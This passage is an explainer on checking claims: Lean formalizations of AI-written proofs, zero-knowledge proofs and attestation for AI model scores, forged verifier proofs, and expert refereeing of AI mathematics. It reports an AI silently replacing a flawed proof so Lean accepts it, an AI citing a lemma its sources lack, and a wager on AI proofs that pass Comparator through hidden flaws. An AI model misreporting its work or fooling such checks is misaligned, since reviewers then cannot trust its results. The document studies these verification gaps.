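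They demonstrate this with the cubic p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into Lean code that compiles. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance of the code does not confirm the written proof.

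One of their Navier–Stokes examples is a lemma about the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function of two variables, periodic in both, N is a fixed combination of first derivatives, and φ is the unknown. The lemma bounds the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m. The bound in the paper depends on derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the bound in the closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

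The extra derivative comes from a small difference in method. Both arguments break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Solving for φ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. After allowing for this, the paper's four extra derivatives leave a sum of terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, and the five in the Lean proof leave terms of roughly (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the paper's short argument looks sound, but Lean has confirmed only the weaker bound. F has derivatives of every order, so the formal proof can use one more.

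Bastounis and colleagues found a second case where the Lean code has a different bound on a pressure term from the paper's and proves it by a substantially different argument. They also put their suspicions to GPT-6 Astra, which located each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. Checking the examples by hand, in both the paper and the code, was slow and delicate.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Avigad and colleagues also see little doubt that the solution is correct, even though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The dispute matters to a mathematician who wants to use part of the paper. If she needs the four-derivative bound for her own work, she cannot rely on Lean for it and has to check the written argument. Torres notes that the Riemann proof avoids this issue because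 Alpöge published no written proof that could differ from the code.

Bastounis and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They imagine a textbook author who picks a polynomial equation containing a number n and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is school algebra if N exists, but otherwise r is undefined and there is nothing to translate.

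For example, the equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so no such N exists. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether N exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general.

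The mathematics limits what a translator can do in the worst case. It gives no estimate of how often translations of ordinary papers fail, and human translators have no known way to avoid the same limit.

In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who later examined the code. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at an algebraic geometry book and found that the successful parts were exactly those already in Mathlib. These failures are more serious than the Navier–Stokes mismatches, because many of the statements themselves were wrong.

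### Ways to read less

A person who wants to know what a theorem says can skip its proof, which usually makes up most of the code. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool, Lean Compass, that finds the code a reader still needs to read. It starts with the theorem and collects the definitions its statement uses, then the definitions those use, and so on. It does not follow links from the proof, because the kernel has already checked the proof. The table gives some of their results. An item is a single definition or theorem.

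| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items left to read | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 | 99.7% |
| A version of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 | 99.7% |
| A theorem on Brownian motion | 227 | 14 | 93.8% |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory | 196 | 94 | 52.0% |
| A result on the security of digital signatures | 9 | 8 | 11.1% |

The average reduction was between 94% and 99% for the three projects that consisted mostly of proofs, but only 27.3% for the digital-signature project, which consisted mostly of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai counted items, not reading time, so a difficult definition counts the same as a trivial one. They also assumed that everything in Mathlib is correct.

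On the same assumption, someone who wants to know whether Alpöge's main theorem is the Riemann hypothesis doesn't need to read any of his 17 million lines, because the statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, an expert would have to read 5,600 lines of definitions, which is a lot even though it is only about 2% of the imported code.

The reader also needs to know that the code proves the statement she has read. A Lean file can introduce its own notation, so a theorem may look standard but mean something else. Rute (2025) discussed a tool that would compare a theorem with a reference statement and allow only a fixed set of axioms. He thought developers should treat any proof the tool wrongly accepts like a kernel bug.

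Comparator now does this job. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that contains the statement and imports only trusted code, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, it relies on other programs, including one that isolates the submitted code and one that exports the proof, with nanoda as an optional second kernel. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche were the two programs that matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's, using a challenge file volunteers wrote. Sutherland reports that con-leche confirmed all five theorems.

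Such a tool cannot check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a wager that experts will be fooled within a year. To win, the authors need an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator despite having a subtle error in its statement or exploiting a bug in Lean. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof, and the flaw must go unnoticed for at least 48 hours.

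Another way to test a statement is to derive a more readable one from it. Robin's inequality is the claim that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ × n × log log n, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and the logarithms are natural. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality holds for all such n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true.

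Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality in Lean, and Maier reports that the combined result passed a full Comparator run. If Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis had been too weak, this derivation should have failed. Because the inequality uses only divisors, logarithms and one constant, many people who could not judge a definition of the zeta function can read it.

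### Certainty without understanding

A mathematician who has read the statement and trusts the kernels knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but she may not know why. Alpöge's unpublished written version would not have helped much. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, which would still be about 200 times as long as the text of Hales's Kepler proof. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), he apologised and said that the pages were real but unfit to serve as a proof document. He did not withdraw the proof.

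Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument greatly, and others have begun to map it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the code. The arithmetic part puts an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The analytic part shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would break that limit, and the zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros on the other side. The people who mapped the proof ran the analytic part through a kernel separately, assuming the arithmetic limit. Most of the difficulty is therefore in proving the limit, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory.

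A readable proof can have the opposite problem. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in the draft.

Avigad and colleagues think that a formal proof nobody can use has little lasting value when the theorem was never seriously in doubt. They mention AI-written code for a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions. A team already formalizing the result tried to clean up the code, but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with AI help. The Riemann hypothesis was in doubt, so the bare Lean file settled something important. The file alone is not enough for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, however. 自由時報 notes that the institute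 will consider a solution only once at least two years have passed since it appeared in a qualifying publication and mathematicians generally accept it.

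## Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation: checking without seeing the data

Anyone who wants to check the Riemann proof can download all of it. A company that sells access to an AI model won't let people download the weights, because a competitor with a copy could offer the same service. If the company announces that its model scored 91% on a test, outsiders have to take its word for it. Cryptographers worked out in the 1980s how the owner of secret data can prove a claim about the data to people who never see it. They call the method a zero-knowledge proof. The *prover* has the secret and the *verifier* wants to check the claim. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists the properties such a proof must have:

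- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince an honest verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

A zero-knowledge proof, unlike a proof in Lean, leaves a dishonest prover some chance of success, but designers can make that chance small enough to ignore.

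### Proving a score of 91%

Suppose the test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and the model answers 910 of them correctly. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. This is often made with a Merkle tree. The company cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single 32-byte string, the root, remains. Changing one weight would change the root, and nobody knows how to find a second set of weights with the same root. The company can later reveal one block and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, about 30 hashes for a billion blocks, and anyone can recompute the root from these.

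The company also mixes random bytes into each block before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected the model was a copy of a freely available one could hash the free model and compare the roots.

Somebody else chooses the questions only after the company has published the root. A company that saw the questions first could train a model on them and then commit to that model.

The company now runs the model on the test and writes the whole computation as equations between whole numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for neural networks. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which is easy to write as equations because each entry in a matrix product equals a sum of products. Other functions are awkward to write as arithmetic, so the company uses a fixed table of permitted inputs and outputs and shows that every input-output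 pair in the computation appears in the table. A few more equations compare the model's answers with the answer key and count the matches. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counts about 600 billion values in the equations for one pass of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 32 billion parameters.

A verifier who checked every equation herself would do as much work as running the model, and she would need the weights. The *sumcheck* protocol replaces a long sum with a short series of questions. For a tiny example, take

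g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 1

and suppose the prover claims that its four values, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 13.

1. The prover adds up g over y alone and sends the resulting formula, 7x + 3. At x = 0 and x = 1 it gives 3 and 10, and the verifier checks that these add up to 13.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, where the formula gives 38. The prover sends g(5, y) = 16y + 11, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 27, add up to 38.
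3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, where the new formula gives 75. She computes g(5, 4) directly and gets 75 as well.

A prover who falsely claimed 14 could not send 7x + 3, because its two values add to 13. He might send 8x + 3 instead, which passes the first check. But two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value. At x = 5, it gives 43 instead of 38. He then has to defend a false claim about a shorter sum, and the direct computation at the end exposes him.

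A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds of this kind. In a proof about a model, the last value depends on the secret weights, so the prover supplies it, along with evidence that it matches the commitment. The prover also masks the messages with random numbers so that they reveal nothing else. Real systems draw the random values from a huge range. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, his proof system for language models.

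At the end, an outsider has the root, the questions, the answer key, the score and the proof, but not the weights. In many systems she also learns the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, because the equations depend on it. She runs a verifying program, which accepts or rejects the proof. Anyone with a computer can now check the score, which only the company could do before. But only the company can make the proof, and the cryptography gives outsiders no way to force it to.

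### What the proofs cost

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Daniel Kang and co-authors, presents ZkAudit. A trainer publishes hashes of the training data and the weights, proves that it trained the model honestly on that data, and then proves that its answers to an auditor's questions about the data or weights are correct. Also in 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues built zkLLM, which could produce proofs for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, in a test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a 183-kilobyte proof, which took 2.4 seconds to check.

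Some, but not all, later systems are much faster. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, and DeepProve both used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to the 91% case because it lets a trainer prove that committed weights reach a claimed score on public text. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, handles by far the largest model. The figures below come from Xia and colleagues for the first four systems and from Solberg for the last two.

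| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | processor server, no GPU | 0.68 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | processor servers, no GPU | 0.34–0.47 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | one A100 GPU | 0.26 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 s |
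| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | one H100 GPU | 0.009 s |

The comparison is rough because the hardware and security levels differ, and the zkLLMPoT figure leaves out some of the model's operations. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, because they reveal some values from inside the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

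Checking a proof takes far less computation than making one. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds to make on a GPU and 19 seconds to check on a single processor core. The proof is a large download at 135 megabytes, while FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes per request. DeepProve's proofs take between 1 and 3.7 seconds to check, and zkLLMPoT's take less than half a second.

At these speeds, proving a test score is affordable. FlashProve works on stretches of up to 1,024 tokens and by default proves the single token that follows, which is enough for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. If every question used all 1,024 tokens, 1,000 questions would take about two and a half hours on one H100, which rents for a few dollars an hour, and would produce about 19 gigabytes of proofs. Proving every reply of a popular chatbot would be much harder to afford. Pogorelec (2026), in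 *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

The method also works for a secret mathematical proof. In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the proof kernel nanoda inside a *zkVM*, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs that an ordinary program ran correctly. They showed they had a valid Lean proof of n + m = m + n without revealing it. This took 16 minutes and produced a 4-kilobyte file that anyone can check in about 0.3 seconds. Lean checks the original proof in 2.6 milliseconds, so using a zkVM makes sense only for someone with a reason to keep the proof secret.

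### Convincing everyone, or only one person

In the sumcheck example, the verifier chose 5 and 4 herself, after the prover had sent his formulas. A recording of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the two could have agreed on the numbers in advance, allowing the prover to pick false formulas that pass.

The *Fiat–Shamir transform* lets anyone check a zero-knowledge proof later by replacing the verifier's random choices with hashes. The prover hashes the claim and everything he has sent so far, and uses the result in place of the verifier's next random number. He can't predict the hash before settling on his message, and an outsider can recompute it from the proof.

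A company might be willing to prove something embarrassing about its model to a regulator but not want a leaked copy of the proof to convince journalists. In 1996 Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo described *designated-verifier proofs* for such cases. The company proves that either its claim is true or it knows the regulator's secret key. The regulator knows she has kept her key secret, so she concludes that the claim is true. But she could have used the key to make an identical-looking proof of a false claim, so a journalist who obtains the proof can't tell from it whether the claim is true. Everyone except the regulator has to rely on her report.

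### Trusted setup

Some proof systems require a set of public parameters that somebody makes from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. Groth16, a widely used system whose proofs are only a few hundred bytes long, shows why. If you leave out the elliptic curves that disguise the numbers, its verifier checks one equation:

A × B = α × β + X × γ + C × δ

The prover supplies A, B and C, and the verifier calculates X from the claim. The Greek letters stand for numbers from the setup, which the public sees only in disguised form. Anyone who knew those numbers could forge a proof of a false claim by calculating its X, choosing any A and B, and solving the equation for C.

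To avoid relying on one person, developers hold a ceremony in which many people each mix in a random number and then delete it. Forging a proof would require all of these numbers, so the setup is safe if at least one participant deleted theirs. An outsider has to trust that someone did, while a participant can rely on having deleted their own.

In February 2026, two cryptocurrency services were emptied after their developers had skipped the second phase of the setup. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* calls the theft from one of them, Veil, the earliest known malicious attack on a live zero-knowledge protocol. Skipping the phase left the parameters γ and δ equal, so an attacker could set A = α, B = β and C = −X and satisfy the verification equation for any claim without knowing any secret. Veil lost about $5,000, which the attacker later returned, according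 to Rekt's *Default Settings*, an anonymous account of the two cases. The other service, FoomCash, lost $2.26 million in what its team described as a rescue by friendly hackers.

Both parameters were public, so anyone could have seen that they were equal. A security firm had audited Veil, but the audit did not cover the verifier.

Proof systems built only from hash functions and error-correcting codes, such as Sable and FlashProve, avoid this kind of setup but produce larger proofs. Other systems still need it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model, using setup parameters that the researchers generated on their own machine. That is fine for measuring speed, but a company that did the same for a real service could keep the secret numbers.

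### What an accepted proof leaves open

A proof about the committed model doesn't show that the company uses that model to answer customers. The company could commit to an expensive model, prove that it scored 91%, and serve a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes that the company prove that each response came from the committed model. A customer could then check that the commitment for her reply matches the one for the test score.

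Even an honest company has difficulty doing this, because the proofs use whole numbers, while the models it serves use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the order of operations. The prover therefore works with an integer version of the model. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the integer version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The 91% is the integer version's score, so the model customers use may do slightly better or worse.

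In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to do without the integer version. The provider runs its model as usual, commits to a record of the computation, and then proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within rounding error. If half the steps were wrong, a sample of 105 would miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have a tiny chance of passing. By design, the default settings tolerate any error rate below half, so a provider could skip almost half of the steps on every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires a sample of 691 steps and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

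The company could also have gamed the test. Commitments are easy to make, so it could publish fifty of them, try all fifty models once the questions appear, and prove only the best result. An outsider can guard against this by insisting on a single commitment before the test. Even then, the proof establishes only the claim as written, just as a Lean theorem with a misleading name establishes only its formal statement. No proof can show whether the answer key is right, whether similar questions were in the training data, or whether a high score means the model is good at anything the outsider cares about.

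The last gap is that the verifier cannot tell whether data it never sees is genuine. If a hospital proves that a model predicts infections correctly in its private records, its commitment shows that it has not altered the records since it published the hash, but the hospital could have made them up beforehand. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* acknowledges this limit for ZkAudit, which cannot detect harmful examples planted in the training data.

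### Forged proofs

Soundness is a property of a protocol on paper, but the verifier runs a program that implements it. Google accidentally demonstrated the difference. In March 2026, its researchers announced that they had found much smaller quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve keys. They kept the circuits secret to keep attackers from using them, and published zero-knowledge proofs of their size. A program tested each secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources the circuit used, and a zkVM called SP1 proved that the program had run.

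In April the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of an even better circuit, which did not exist. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes two mistakes in the counting program that made this possible. An instruction with an invalid code number could still carry out its operation while skipping the counter. The program also let one quantum bit serve as both the input and the output of an operation, which erased it, although a real quantum circuit can't do this. The forged proof passed Google's original verifier:

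| | Google's low-qubit circuit | Forged circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Quantum bits | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates, a costly operation | 2.7 million | 0 |

Google fixed the program, and its own circuits were unaffected. The zkVM had worked correctly throughout, but it had proved only that the program ran, and the program was faulty. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had reproduced and improved on the hidden circuits by June, so people no longer had to rely on the proof alone.

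Other mistakes were in the proof systems themselves. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security company OtterSec, describes the same flaw in six of them: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Their developers had applied the Fiat–Shamir transform but left some of the prover's values, or parts of the claim, out of the hash. An attacker could work out all the "random" numbers first and choose those values afterwards. In the simplest cases, this only required solving a linear equation to make the final check pass. OtterSec set a public challenge to use the flaw to "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The developers have fixed all six systems, usually with one or two lines of code. OtterSec partly blames the academic literature, because papers usually describe the live version of a protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash.

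In April, OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) reported a related mistake in the software behind Dusk, a cryptocurrency then worth about $60 million. The verifier used four numbers from the prover without checking them against the trusted values, so a forger could have created unlimited coins.

An audit may stop protecting users when the code changes. An AI auditor built by the cryptography company Axiom (not the firm that formalized the classification of finite simple groups) found a soundness bug in a verifier made by StarkWare. Human auditors had examined the code in July 2025, but a reorganization introduced the bug about eleven months later, shortly before Axiom found it. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditing system took more than nine hours to find a critical bug in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. General-purpose models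 with simpler instructions had found nothing exploitable in the same code.

### Using Lean to check the verifier

A proof in Lean can cover every possible input, including ones an attacker invents. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, though Solberg points out that they only tested the programs that implement it. A proof about the protocol alone would not have prevented Google's problem, which was in a program.

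Fully verifying the software as well is hard. Succinct, the company that makes SP1, announced in October 2025 that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified all 62 core processor instructions in a new version of the zkVM. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51. One theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1, which is impossible, so it proved nothing about SP1. For four instructions that read two or four bytes from memory, the theorems compared SP1 with a specification for reading a single byte. An AI-assisted audit found both kinds of mistake.

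Gunton also reports a completeness bug, in which SP1 mishandled a jump instruction and could not produce proofs for some valid programs. The bug could block honest provers but would not make cheating easier, and Succinct has fixed it.

Lean can also be part of a search for bugs. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits used AI agents for six months to build tools for examining the Miden zkVM, including a Lean model of how it runs programs. The work yielded 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. The tools also uncovered an unchecked input that would have let a dishonest prover forge signatures and steal users' money.

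As with proof kernels, far more people can run a verifier than can judge its code. Users can at least cross-check Lean's kernels by running them on the same exported file, but FlashProve and Sable proofs have different formats and need different verifiers.

### Attestation: trusting the chip maker

Attestation replaces most of the mathematics with a signature from a chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key and a protected area into each chip. The computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter this area, which is called a trusted execution environment. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs a report containing the hash. A checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program she expected.

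For the 91% claim, that program would load the weights, confirm that they match the commitment, run the test and put the score in the report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that ran AI safety tests this way, so that outsiders did not have to trust the auditor's staff or computers. In April, the paper rejected zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters because they took far too much computation. Sable and FlashProve have since made that judgement out of date for occasional tests.

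Attestation is still much faster than proving. The protected area usually slows a program only modestly, whereas proving a computation takes tens of times as long as running it, so a provider can attest to every reply. The program can also run the company's real floating-point model instead of an integer version. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends trusted hardware where people accept relying on the chip, checks of a random sample for a fast, continuous stream of outputs, and full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits whose evidence must rest on cryptography alone.

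Hardware attestation requires trust in the chip maker. Song lists three risks: somebody could steal the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software could have a flaw, or secrets could leak through side channels such as timing and power use. Researchers have extracted keys from chips of this kind several times, in some cases with inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. Physical attacks are especially important here because the company under examination often owns the computer. With one stolen key, it could sign any number of false reports until the manufacturer discovered the theft and cancelled the key. Running the test in a third party's data centre would reduce this risk.

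Anybody can verify the signature on a hardware attestation in a fraction of a second, but only the manufacturer and a few specialist laboratories can investigate whether the chip protects its key. With a zero-knowledge proof, the mathematics and the verifier's code can both be public, so any expert who doubts them can check them for mistakes.

### A physical version: inspecting warheads

When a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, arms inspectors need to know that its metal containers hold genuine ones. A computer can't prove this, and measuring a warhead closely would reveal its secret design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the cryptographer Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge solution in the journal *Nature*.

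The inspector compares each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and each detector behind it counts the neutrons that reach it. These counts would reveal the object's internal structure, so the host country secretly loads each detector beforehand with a starting count that cancels out this information.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. If about 300 neutrons pass through the centre of a genuine warhead and 800 through its edge, the host preloads the centre detector with about 700 and the edge detector with about 200. Both then finish near 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through the centre, the centre detector finishes near 1,150.

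Neutron counts also vary randomly, and higher counts vary more. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17, while one that averages 800 varies by about 28. An inspector who repeated the measurement could recover the design from these differences, so the host has to vary the starting counts randomly too, by amounts that make the total vary by about 32 everywhere.

A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which one to use on the template and which on the object. A set loaded to suit the fake has an even chance of being used on the template, where it gives the wrong total. A cheating host would escape detection through ten such rounds about once in a thousand attempts.

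Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell when two arrangements differed. The inspector has to be present and make the random choices herself, because a government that was absent could not tell from a recording whether she and the host had agreed on the choices beforehand. The comparison also shows only that the object matches the template, and anything that matches a fake template is also fake. The inspector therefore needs her own grounds for believing the template is real, such as having picked it at random from the missiles on active duty.

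## Checks that need rare expertise, and what AI help changes

Proof kernels and zero-knowledge verifiers check claims already written in a form a program can process. Most research isn't written that way. A new proof is usually written in English and symbols, so someone who knows the field has to read it to find out whether it is right.

### What an expert adds

Written proofs leave out most of their steps. The author says that something follows "by standard arguments" and relies on the reader to fill the gap. A specialist can often do this in her head, but a reader from outside the field cannot, and may not be able to tell whether the gap is easy to fill or contains all the difficulty of the proof.

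First Proof, a project in which academic mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published, has made its referees' reports public. In June, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported on 39 AI-written solutions to ten problems. One problem concerns a set of weights that add up to 1, where a coin is flipped for each weight and lands heads with probability p. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? This fails at p = 0.4, for instance, because with three weights of 1/3, at least two coins must land heads for the total to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is only 0.352.

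A solution submitted by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a lemma that it attributed to published work. The referees found that the cited sources did not contain the lemma. They also recognised that a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, an open problem, so the lemma was very unlikely to be a known result. To a reader without their expertise, it would have looked like a plausible inequality with a citation.

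Experts also know which step of a proof is likely to be hardest, and they read it most carefully. Another problem asked whether a heat equation with random noise can have more than one long-run statistical state. ChatGPT tried to prove that it cannot, but treated a theorem that holds for almost every starting state as though it held for all of them. The hard part of the problem was dealing with the exceptions. All three referees rejected the proof, and the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble pinpointing the error.

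This was typical of the AI solutions, which Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford and colleagues report tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Fluent technical language, which readers of human work often take as a sign of competence, is a poor guide to AI work. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid describes errors that no human who understood the vocabulary would make.

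It also takes an expert to judge whether a correct result is important. Some months before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to have real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. James Maynard of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the result seemed to contain a real new idea but offered no route to the hypothesis itself. Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and the exceptions could make up 0% of them, just as perfect squares make up 0% of whole numbers even though there are infinitely many squares. So 67.2% does not mean that the hypothesis is two thirds proved, as a layperson might think.

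### Who read the unit distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, with an exponent that approaches 1. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, doubling n raises the number of pairs per point by about 1%.

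The proof treats points as complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. One number with absolute value 1 is (3 + 4i)/5, which comes from factoring 5 as (2 + i)(2 − i) and dividing the first factor by the second. Erdős's own construction stays in this number system and uses more and more primes that factor as 5 does. The AI model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors.

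The argument fails unless such a sequence exists. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that derives the sequence's existence from a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich. The theorem guarantees that a certain kind of group is infinite if it has d generators and at most d²/4 relations. The group in the paper has 5 generators and at most 6 relations. Anyone can confirm that 6 is less than 5²/4, or 6.25, but it takes a specialist in algebraic number theory to confirm that those numbers are right and that the theorem applies to this group.

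Few people did that reading before the announcement. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney at OpenAI verified the proof. They asked Daniel Litt, a number theorist, to check it because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction. Litt writes that he did not take long to convince himself. He and eight other outside mathematicians wrote the *Remarks*. Its bibliography lists a web page they consulted on 9 May, so outside work on the proof had probably begun at least eleven days before the announcement.

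Even those nine could not all check the same things. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had not heard of the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, could explain why the problem mattered. He also asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about discrete geometry, and answered with a moderate yes, because it showed that number theory had more to offer the field than people had suspected. He added that some colleagues might be disappointed that the proof contains no powerful new geometric tools.

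The readers both checked and improved the proof. The model had used several primes at once, and Sawin saw that one was enough. The finished argument fits in a few pages, which Victor Wang says made verification fairly smooth. He thought people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI systems to convince people that they have a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared for this.

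Within weeks, a computer-checked proof supported the experts' verdict. Buzzard recounts in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that by 26 May the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean proof that assumed the deep number theory. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean proof that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. He had guided an AI model for three weeks to produce its 1.2 million lines.

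The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Terence Tao of UCLA has a stricter test of whether a solution is complete. He asks whether somebody can give a talk about it and answer questions. Nine people were willing to do the work of understanding the unit distance disproof, but the problem was one of the best known in its field.

### Thirty referees, two days

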